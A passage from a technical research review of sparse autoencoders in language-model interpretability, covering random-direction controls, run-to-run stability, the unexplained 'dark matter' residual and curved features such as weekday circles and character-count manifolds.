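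The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different restricted SAEs, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen one. The table gives the results separately for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Guessing would score 0.5 in the probing columns.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
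| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matches the trained SAE in every column. The frozen decoder comes close on single-latent probing but does little better at editing than making no change. Korznikov and colleagues also drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they were not completely random. With directions drawn uniformly, the frozen decoder scored 0.67 on single-latent probing.

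Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of readability and probing, because both scores depend on when a latent is active, and the trained encoder determines that. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control. The frozen encoder's single-latent probing score of 0.64 keeps about three fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because a few of more than 70,000 random latents will correlate with almost any concept. It did much worse on automated interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

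The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to any feature perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only 0.02, so training can align every latent with a feature far more closely than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64.

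Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the SAEBench tests repeatedly on one unchanged SAE. Single-latent probing scores varied enough that a difference between two single measurements is reliable only from about 0.035, so a gap of 0.03 could be noise. With five latents, the threshold is about 0.012. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE three times, and their significance tests favoured the fully trained version in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained.

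So fully trained SAEs usually score better, but by less than one would expect if these scores mainly measured whether the directions were right. Chanin found more serious faults in two other SAEBench scores, which measure how selectively removing latents affects a probe. At some settings, both scores fell as training continued. Even the better tests often could not distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, only 7 of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation between runs.

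### Control over a known circuit

A more demanding test uses a task whose mechanism researchers already understand in some detail. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Earlier work traced how particular attention heads find the repeated name and copy the other one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether SAE latents could control this process.

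They first built a dictionary from labelled prompts, with one direction for each name in each role and one for each order of the names. To find each direction, they averaged the activations of all prompts with the corresponding property and subtracted the overall average. Swapping one of these directions for another changed the model's answer as intended more than 80% of the time, judged against replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that had the desired property. This is good evidence that the model's activations on this task are close to sparse sums of meaningful directions.

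For the SAEs, they searched for the few latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the desired one. The search did not depend on what the latents seemed to mean, so it did not penalise an SAE for dividing the information in an unexpected way. In SAEs trained on prompts from this task, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name of the recipient. These edits were larger and less reliable than those made with the labelled dictionary.

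When Makelov and colleagues froze the decoder directions of these task-specific SAEs at random values, control became much worse. This test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones, unlike some of the standard scores. But the frozen SAEs did about as well as SAEs trained normally on general web text, which often needed 32 or more latents for a noticeable effect. Researchers usually want to use these general-purpose SAEs, which had no clear advantage over random directions on this task. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, and better ones might do more.

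Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs could miss information the model was using. One attention head represented both the repeated name and the other name, and removing either affected the answer by a similar amount. The SAEs found many latents for the other name but few for the repeated one, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the longer directions, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name.

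### Agreement between training runs

If SAEs recover a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

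Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE can therefore miss properties that another run would find. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it.

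Overall agreement does not show which latents to trust. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappeared. They matched latents by decoder direction alone, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Chance does not explain the matches, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would almost never be this similar.

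Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a number of stable latents from the reconstruction did much more harm, both to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, than removing four times as many unstable ones. This was true even though the larger group was active more often in total. Individually, unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

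Latents were also more stable for trained models than for random ones. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents reappeared consistently, although many still had high automated interpretability scores. The difference in stability is therefore stronger evidence than interpretability scores that training the language model gives its activations structure that an SAE can recover.

Some of the disagreement between runs may arise because SAEs can represent the same structure in different ways. The directions of unstable latents tended to lie in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable ones, and this region was similar from run to run. To see how that could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 80 random features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 reliably, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a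 quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane, but their directions within it differed between runs. This mechanism can therefore produce unstable latents, but the experiment doesn't show that it produces all those in GPT-2.

A latent can reappear in every run without being a feature, because a training objective that strongly favours certain solutions can produce the same mistake each time. In the toy experiment described earlier with two pairs of opposite features, nearly every SAE learned the same wrong diagonals because the L1 penalty favoured them. The same caution applies to the most stable SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, which used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. Of their latents, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents.

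### Latents made of other latents

Even a stable latent may not be a basic unit. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. It reconstructed many latents as sparse sums of more general ones. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people.

Researchers have also moved latents between sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes. Some latents from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, because they captured information that the smaller one had missed. Others could only replace latents that the smaller SAE already had, because they described the same information in finer detail. None of the sizes tested gave a dictionary that was both complete and made of indivisible parts.

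This fits the tendency of sparsity objectives to favour combined latents, such as the "blue square" latent described earlier. But the breakdown of "Einstein" doesn't prove that the model builds Einstein from those parts. The model could have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to overlap with the one for scientists. A meta-SAE would give the same kind of result in both cases, since it returns a sparse decomposition of whatever directions it receives.

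### Comparisons with probes and prompting

An SAE could be useful in practice even if its latents were not the model's own features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers that used SAE latents with ordinary logistic regression on the activations, across 113 datasets. They focused on conditions where a good dictionary should help: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE classifiers won on some datasets but did worse on average in all four conditions. Adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

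Wu and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting concepts and steering models. The other steering methods included asking for the concept in the prompt, training the model further, and adding the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive with the best methods at either task.

Part of the steering gap came from the choice of latents. The text that activates a latent depends on its encoder, while the effect of steering depends on its decoder direction, so a latent that detects a concept may do little to make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov later scored latents separately for these two roles and found that few scored high on both. Steering worked two to three times as well when they left out latents with little effect on the output, which made SAEs competitive with some methods trained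 on labelled examples.

These comparisons show that an SAE is seldom the best tool when labels are available, but they are a poor guide to whether SAEs find real features. A probe has the advantage of labels for the one concept being tested, and it can combine thousands of activations to predict that concept. Neither comparison measured how well SAEs find concepts that nobody had thought to label.

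### Structure in the data or in the model

Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq give a more general reason for doubt in the Apollo Research post mentioned earlier. Activations depend on the text as well as on the model. If a pattern in the text affects the activations in a consistent way, a latent for that pattern improves the reconstruction, even if no later layer uses the pattern.

Stefan Heimersheim gives a hypothetical example in a forum post about whether SAEs find the features a model has learned. A language model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE is then trained on that model's activations on text that includes it. The SAE would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, even though nothing in its training would have led the model to reserve a direction for that format.

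The difference could matter for safety. In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE trained on a model playing strategy games learns a latent for strategic deception, but the model represents only something broader, such as power dynamics. The latent would detect deception in the games but could miss it elsewhere. Training the SAE on the same text as the model would not remove the problem, because a concept can be common in the text even if the model doesn't use it.

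Readers of Apollo Research's post raised several objections, including that some of the problems it describes amount to finding the right information but dividing it up differently from the model, and that activations alone can reveal that a space splits into independent parts. Apollo Research replied that the split may exist in the activations without the model treating the parts separately. In the same exchange, it agreed that this was "not a knockdown argument", which is why it wrote in the title only that the approach may be doomed.

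The controls partly support both sides. Readable latents in models with random weights show that an SAE can describe structure that training did not create. But stable latents in GPT-2 and board positions in the chess model depended on training, so text statistics alone do not explain them. Steering shows that some directions affect later layers, but not that the model treats each one as a unit, because any direction that overlaps with a variable the model uses will also have an effect.

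Heimersheim suggests a stricter test: telling real SAE latents from similar invented ones by looking at the model instead of the dataset. The error-correction experiments described earlier come close to this. In them, SAE latents behaved slightly more like separate units in Gemma 2 9B than random directions did, but less so than differences between prompts that varied in one concept.

There is also direct evidence that SAEs trained to compress activations can use many latents on directions that barely affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and Sharkey, who compared ordinary SAEs with ones trained to preserve the model's output. At one point in the model, the direction with the most variance had almost no effect on the output after the first token. The ordinary SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while the one trained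 to preserve the output used two.

Another response is to decompose the weights, which do not depend on the input text. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a small language model (about 67 million parameters) into simple components, only a few of which should matter on any one token. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times that of their main run, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. They compared the method with dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation using sparse latents, and found that the number of latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. The stable count suggests that the method is finding divisions in the model instead of using as many components as it is given. However, the components do not yet meet their own definition, because an adversarial search found combinations of supposedly unimportant ones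 whose removal changed the output drastically.

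## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Even a very large sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves a residual, the part of each activation vector that it fails to reconstruct. Researchers often call this residual "dark matter", but they use the phrase for at least three different quantities.

### Three quantities called dark matter

The usual one is unexplained variance, which does not depend on whether the model uses the missing part.

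Another is the influence that passes through error nodes in a circuit graph, a diagram of how a model's components produce one particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) builds such graphs by replacing a model's feedforward layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, a transcoder has sparse latents, but it is trained to reproduce the layers' outputs. The graph has a node for each active latent and error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The graph doesn't explain what produces these errors, so any influence that passes through an error node is unexplained. In an 18-layer model, about 39% of the weighted influence on the output passed through error nodes.

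The phrase can also refer to prompts for which the finished graph does not help. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

| Quantity | Model | Measure | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | GPT-4 | Estimated minimum for SAEs with 32 active latents | 20% |
| Influence through error nodes | Anthropic's 18-layer model | Share of weighted influence on the output | 39% |
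| Unexplained prompts | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Share of prompts without a satisfying graph | About 75% |

These percentages measure different things. Small errors in each layer can add up to a large share of the influence on the output. If 95% of the influence at every step came through latents, only about 60% of the influence along a ten-step path would avoid error nodes (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The share of prompts left unexplained also depends on which prompts the researchers chose and what they accepted as an explanation.

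### When one direction has most of the variance

Unexplained variance can look negligible when it is not. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lay along a single direction. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text.

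SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

total fraction unexplained ≈ (1 − w) × fraction unexplained in all other directions.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance (w ≈ 0.999). An SAE with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Across the models tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. Leaving out the first token removes the problem in Llama 3.1 8B, where the dominant direction's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3%, but not in Qwen, where it is still 99.7%.

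The same direction distorts a common measure of a latent's importance, which is how much the model's loss rises when that latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents by this measure had no counterpart in an SAE from another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. TopK SAEs can build the dominant direction from several latents that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel, so removing one latent leaves some of those components uncancelled. In four models, Delisle and Tan reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss by removing only the component of each latent outside the dominant direction.

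The reversal affects only the top of the ranking. Across all latents, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, so the reversal may not conflict with the finding that stable latents matter more than unstable ones in GPT-2.

They also trained SAEs on activations without the dominant direction, then added it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error in the other directions by 33.9% in Qwen but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models they tested. Most of the residual therefore has some other cause.

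### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

If the residual consisted only of features that the SAE had no room for, a large enough dictionary should eliminate it. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their reconstruction error. With n latents, of which L0 are active on each token, the fraction of variance unexplained is approximately

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln L0 − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln L0 ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln L0).

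Only the first term depends on n, the number of latents, so adding latents cannot reduce the error below the second term. With 32 active latents, the formula becomes 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20, which gives an error of 0.42 with 131,000 latents, 0.30 with 16 million and 0.25 with a billion. At 16 million latents, the constant 0.20 already makes up two thirds of the error, and halving the rest would take about 70 times as many latents.

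Allowing more active latents lowers the floor only slightly, to about 0.18 at an L0 of 128. The formula implies that halving the floor would require about 3,500 times as many active latents, but it cannot hold that far because reconstruction becomes trivial once L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

The floor is an extrapolation, since no SAE reached it. A term that falls extremely slowly would look much like a constant over the sizes that Gao and colleagues tested. They had not expected a floor, but including one made the fit substantially better. They suggest that activations may contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. As a control, they considered Gaussian noise, which is much harder for an SAE to model. The SAE's error on this noise falls as a power of n with an exponent close to zero.

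A rough calculation shows why the exponent is so small. Among n random directions in d dimensions, the one closest to a given noise vector accounts for about 2 ln n/d of its squared length. Choosing L0 latents one after another therefore leaves about n^(−2·L0/d) of the squared length unexplained. With 32 active latents in 4,096 dimensions, the exponent is about 0.016, a tenth of the 0.163 in the fitted formula. Going from 131,000 latents to a billion would reduce the unexplained share only from 83% to 72%.

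Noise could therefore produce the apparent floor, but so could anything else that takes very many latents to describe. Curved features, the subject of the next section, are one candidate.

### Dividing the residual into parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the residual consists of. They model it as a sum of three parts:

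- Features that the SAE has not learned, which should shrink as the dictionary grows.
- A dense part of the activation, such as noise or nonlinear features, which no sparse sum of directions can represent.
- Error that the SAE introduces by getting the directions or values of its learned features wrong.

To separate these parts, they tested how well a linear function of the activation vector could predict the residual. They used activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, about 150,000 for fitting and 97,000 for testing. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily.

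The best linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the residual vector, depending on the SAE. This share was lower for SAEs with more latents or more active latents. A linear function predicted the residual's squared length much better, explaining 70–95% of its variance.

If the residual were a sum of sparse features, its squared length would be predictable from the activations. Suppose the features are perpendicular and feature i always has the value sᵢ when active. The squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which a weighted sum of activations can compute exactly. The prediction becomes less accurate if the values vary or the directions overlap.

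Engels and colleagues split the residual into the linear error, which the linear map predicts, and the nonlinear error, which is the remainder. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, wider SAEs had less linear error, but the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the activations' variance. This held on individual tokens as well as on average, and large SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. The natural interpretation is that the linear error contains the unlearned features and the dense part, while the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error.

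That interpretation assumes that the linear map can isolate the unlearned features and the dense part, which it can do only if they lie in a subspace perpendicular to the features the SAE has learned. Engels and colleagues point out that otherwise some of the unlearned features and dense part will count as nonlinear error, so the nonlinear error is only an upper limit on what the SAE introduces. Superposition makes a perpendicular subspace unlikely, because a dictionary of 16,000 latents in a model with fewer than 5,000 dimensions can easily span the whole space.

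They checked the method on artificial data. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, passed them through the SAE again, masked some latents to imitate unlearned features, and added known amounts of noise. The estimated dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

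But the method failed when they built the activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Even without noise, the estimated nonlinear error rose and then fell as they masked more features, when it should have stayed at zero. They suggest that random directions lack some structure that SAE latents have, and cite Giglemiani and colleagues, who had difficulty building realistic artificial activations.

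The failure follows from the overlap alone. Suppose the missing features hold a share q of the variance, both they and the learned features are spread evenly over all directions, and the SAE makes no other error. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then q times the activation vector, which leaves unexplained a share of the total variance equal to

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

This is zero when nothing or everything is missing and largest when half is missing. With q = 0.2, the method would give a nonlinear error of 0.16, so four fifths of the missing features would look like error introduced by the SAE.

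This problem is probably not the whole explanation for Gemma. If it were, widening an SAE enough to reduce q from 0.3 to 0.2 would also reduce the nonlinear error from 0.21 to 0.16. But in the middle layers, that error hardly changed. So part of the residual persists as dictionaries grow, although the method cannot determine how much of it comes from the SAE and how much was already in the activations.

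Other tests found modest differences between the linear and nonlinear errors. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of that error's variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The latents for the linear error were also about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are consistent with unlearned features lying mostly in the linear error, but they are too small to show that the two errors have separate origins.

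A better choice of active latents did not help much either. Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's directions fixed and replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the combination of latents that best fits each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They could predict between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error from SAE outputs in earlier parts of the model, so some of that error has structure that the model computed earlier.

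### How much the missing part matters to the model

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found evidence that the residual affects the model's predictions. Replacing activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. The SAEs' errors seemed to lie in the directions to which the model was most sensitive.

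Most of this difference came from the choice of random directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* instead used the difference between two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones. These errors had effects much closer to those of the SAE errors, and about equal to them in layer 6. The result varied between layers, so it does not show that the choice of directions explains the difference throughout the model.

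The residual still harms the model's predictions, even if it is no worse than a realistic random error. Engels and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 9B, adding either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction improved predictions roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, so the model was using information in both. Gao and colleagues found that, among SAEs with the same L0, the damage to predictions followed a power law in the reconstruction error. Unexplained variance is therefore a reasonable guide when comparing similar SAEs, but it does not identify which missing directions cause the damage.

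The errors matter more when an explanation runs through many layers. Samuel Marks and colleagues included SAE errors as separate terms in their circuits for verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The model's performance on the task dropped severely when they removed the errors for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and dropped less when they removed those for the attention and feedforward outputs. A short list of readable latents can therefore account for a behaviour only when combined with error terms that nobody can read. The error nodes in *Circuit Tracing* play the same role, so their share of the influence is a better measure of an explanation's completeness than unexplained variance.

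Experiments at Anthropic in 2026 gave an extreme example of the difference between variance and effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that finds, for each token in a model's vocabulary, a direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. The researchers obtained a vector for a concept by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about it and subtracting the average activation for other concepts. They then approximated this vector with a combination of 16 token directions, which together typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

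They next asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its chosen concept for another. When they swapped only the small component, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping only the remainder, which holds about 93% of the variance, succeeded in 5%. That rate fell to zero when they blocked the remainder from affecting the token directions in later layers.

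The researchers scaled both changes to the same length, so the experiment compares the components' directions, not their effects at natural size. The remainder is normally almost four times as long as the other component. But in a related experiment it had little effect even at several times the strength, so its greater length probably would not make its effect comparable. A more important limitation is that the researchers chose the token directions for their effect on the model's words and then tested what the model reported, so the remainder may still matter for other kinds of processing.

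An SAE that reconstructed only the larger component would explain 93% of the concept vector's variance but lose most of what determined the model's answer, which was in the smaller component. Neither component was an actual SAE residual, however.

### Could the residual come from computation in superposition?

If a layer computes many features with shared neurons, there are three ways this could contribute to the residual, each with different consequences.

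The layer could contain more computed features than the SAE has latents. As calculated earlier, a dictionary for every pairwise AND can need hundreds of billions of latents, so any existing SAE would miss the rare ones. If so, the error should fall slowly as the dictionary grows, at a rate that depends on how quickly features become rarer. This explanation does not predict a true floor, but a long enough series of rare features could look like one. The shrinking linear error in Gemma fits this explanation, but it would also fit a long series of rare features that the model stores without computing them in superposition.

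Interference could also make the SAE's encoder misestimate the values of features it has learned. If the activations are exact sums of feature directions and the SAE has the right directions and values, the reconstruction is perfect however much the directions overlap. But an encoder that estimates each of k active features by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction makes a typical error of √(k/d) in each value, where d is the dimension of the activation space. The resulting reconstruction error is about k/d of the signal's squared length.

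Interference from 32 active features in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.8%, compared with a fitted floor of 20%. About 800 features would have to be active at once for interference to reach that floor. Choosing better directions cannot reduce interference much, because the minimum average given earlier is already close to 1/d per active feature when features greatly outnumber dimensions. The gradient pursuit result is also evidence that misreading is not the main cause. If it were, a better encoder should have reduced the nonlinear error.

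The remaining possibility is that the activations themselves contain noise from earlier computations. Heimersheim and Mendel expect networks in superposition to have small errors in many features at once. Suppose a layer writes m features along nearly perpendicular directions, each with an independent error of typical size ε. The noise then has a squared length of about mε², while k active features with the value 1 have a squared length of about k. The ratio is

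noise / signal ≈ mε²/k.

With a million features and 32 active, errors of only 0.0025 per feature would make this ratio 0.2. These errors would barely affect later layers, because in 4,096 dimensions their combined noise would shift the reading of any one feature by about 0.04, far below a threshold of 0.5. An SAE could not represent such noise sparsely, so the noise would remain however large the dictionary was, as the floor seems to.

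This shows that noise from superposition could be large enough, but the theory does not predict that it is. An error of 0.00025 would give a ratio of 0.002, and the rounding layers described earlier can remove incoming noise completely. The published bounds limit the error in reading a single feature, often for the worst set of active features and usually only up to constant or logarithmic factors. Converting them into a share of variance requires m, k and the distribution of errors in a real model, and nobody knows any of these for GPT-4. So no interference bound yet yields the 20% figure or its slow decline as L0 increases.

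Removing the SAE residual made the predictions of both GPT-4 and Gemma worse. Removing noise that later layers suppress should not do this, so such noise is unlikely to make up most of the residual, though it could make up some of it. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that small changes along the direction of the SAE error had little effect at first, as they would if later layers suppressed small errors.

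It is also unclear whether an SAE would leave this kind of noise in the residual or turn it into active latents. When Heimersheim and Mendel fed random directions into an SAE for GPT-2, between 10 and 20,000 latents became active, most often around 30. They doubted whether the encoder was suitable for such inputs.

Researchers could test these possibilities on a network known to compute in superposition, such as the trained AND networks or the hand-built network of small rotations. Because the features and their errors are known in these networks, researchers could measure how much of an SAE's residual consists of each, check whether the linear split assigns them correctly, and find which part the network does not need.

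## Curved and multi-dimensional features

So far, this report has treated a feature as a single direction, usually with a value of 0 or 1. Some concepts fit this description poorly. The days of the week form a cycle, and a character count can take many values, with neighbouring values almost interchangeable. In several language models, the activations for such concepts lie along curves that span two or more dimensions.

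### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for such features. They expected an SAE to represent a two-dimensional feature using many latents with similar directions. They therefore sorted the latents of a GPT-2 SAE into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and plotted the results. In one cluster, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order. Two other clusters also contained circles, one for the months and one for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

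A two-dimensional cloud of points could still be two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they measure how close a cloud comes to each:

- The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information is how much one coordinate reveals about the other. It is never zero on a circle, where one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.
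- The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some straight line. It is high if the cloud consists of two features that are never active together, because many points then lie on one axis.

The weekday cluster scored 0.95 bits on the first test and 0.475 on the second. On a combined score, the clusters for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The circles therefore scored high, but so did other clusters, and Engels and colleagues could not say whether those were features they had failed to interpret.

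They tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

An experiment on Llama and Mistral moved the activation on the day's name to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Across positions throughout the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

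The plane therefore contains enough information to identify the day. But the model may not calculate by rotating around the circle, since a model that only checked which of seven regions contained the point would respond in much the same way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues in which Llama used base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though it represented them in a circle.

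### Seven points or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also found that adding "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday's activation towards the previous or next day, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues tested this, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, by fitting a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moving activations around it at a steady speed. When they did this in an early layer, activations in later layers changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. This resembles the activation plateaus described earlier, with one plateau per day.

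They found little sign that the model uses the positions on the ring between days. Stating the time of day moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. They then used prompts that ended just before an hour, such as a sentence about when a train leaves. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

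Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either. They moved activations towards the centre of the ring instead of along it. In ordinary web text, different contexts mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together.

The weekday circle therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the step-like response comes from the model's predictions of the weekday names, although some of it remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. Weekdays are also discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous quantities such as temperature.

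### Counting characters along a curve

A character count can take many values. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but its input tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

Averaging the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gave 150 points along a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. The ranges overlapped, and they were wider at higher counts. Two or three latents were active at a time, and their relative strengths were enough to approximate the points in between.

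The curve affects the output. Removing its six dimensions hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than otherwise. Replacing the component in those dimensions with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at the preceding line break. An attention head does this by rotating one curve relative to the other. Before the rotation, the vectors for a count and a width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, a count lines up almost perfectly with a width slightly larger than itself, so the head attends to the preceding line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can, and their outputs add up to a new curve for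 the number of characters remaining. Late in the model, this number and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

A single direction would not work as well as a curve. Placing 150 counts along a line requires either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts. Linear operations can rotate a curve but can only stretch or shift a line. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use far more dimensions than the task needs. Even so, a linear probe predicted the count from a single direction with an R² of 0.985, so a successful one-dimensional probe does not show that a feature is one-dimensional.

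Gurnee and colleagues made little progress in understanding the task with probes and interventions alone until they looked at the latents. But the latents split one curve into ten pieces with many interactions between them, which they call a "complexity tax". Describing the curve directly removed much of this complexity, though they could do so only because they knew which quantity the curve represented.

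### How latents cover a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways for an SAE to cover a curve:

- In compact capture, a small group of latents acts as coordinate axes for the space that contains the curve. The same group reconstructs every point.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own piece, and latents for different pieces are rarely active together.
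- In dilution, the pieces overlap, and reconstructing the curve takes more latents than the space has dimensions.

In the first experiments, TopK SAEs were trained on artificial sums of known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices. Compact capture was best when the SAE allowed about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with many more, they became diluted.

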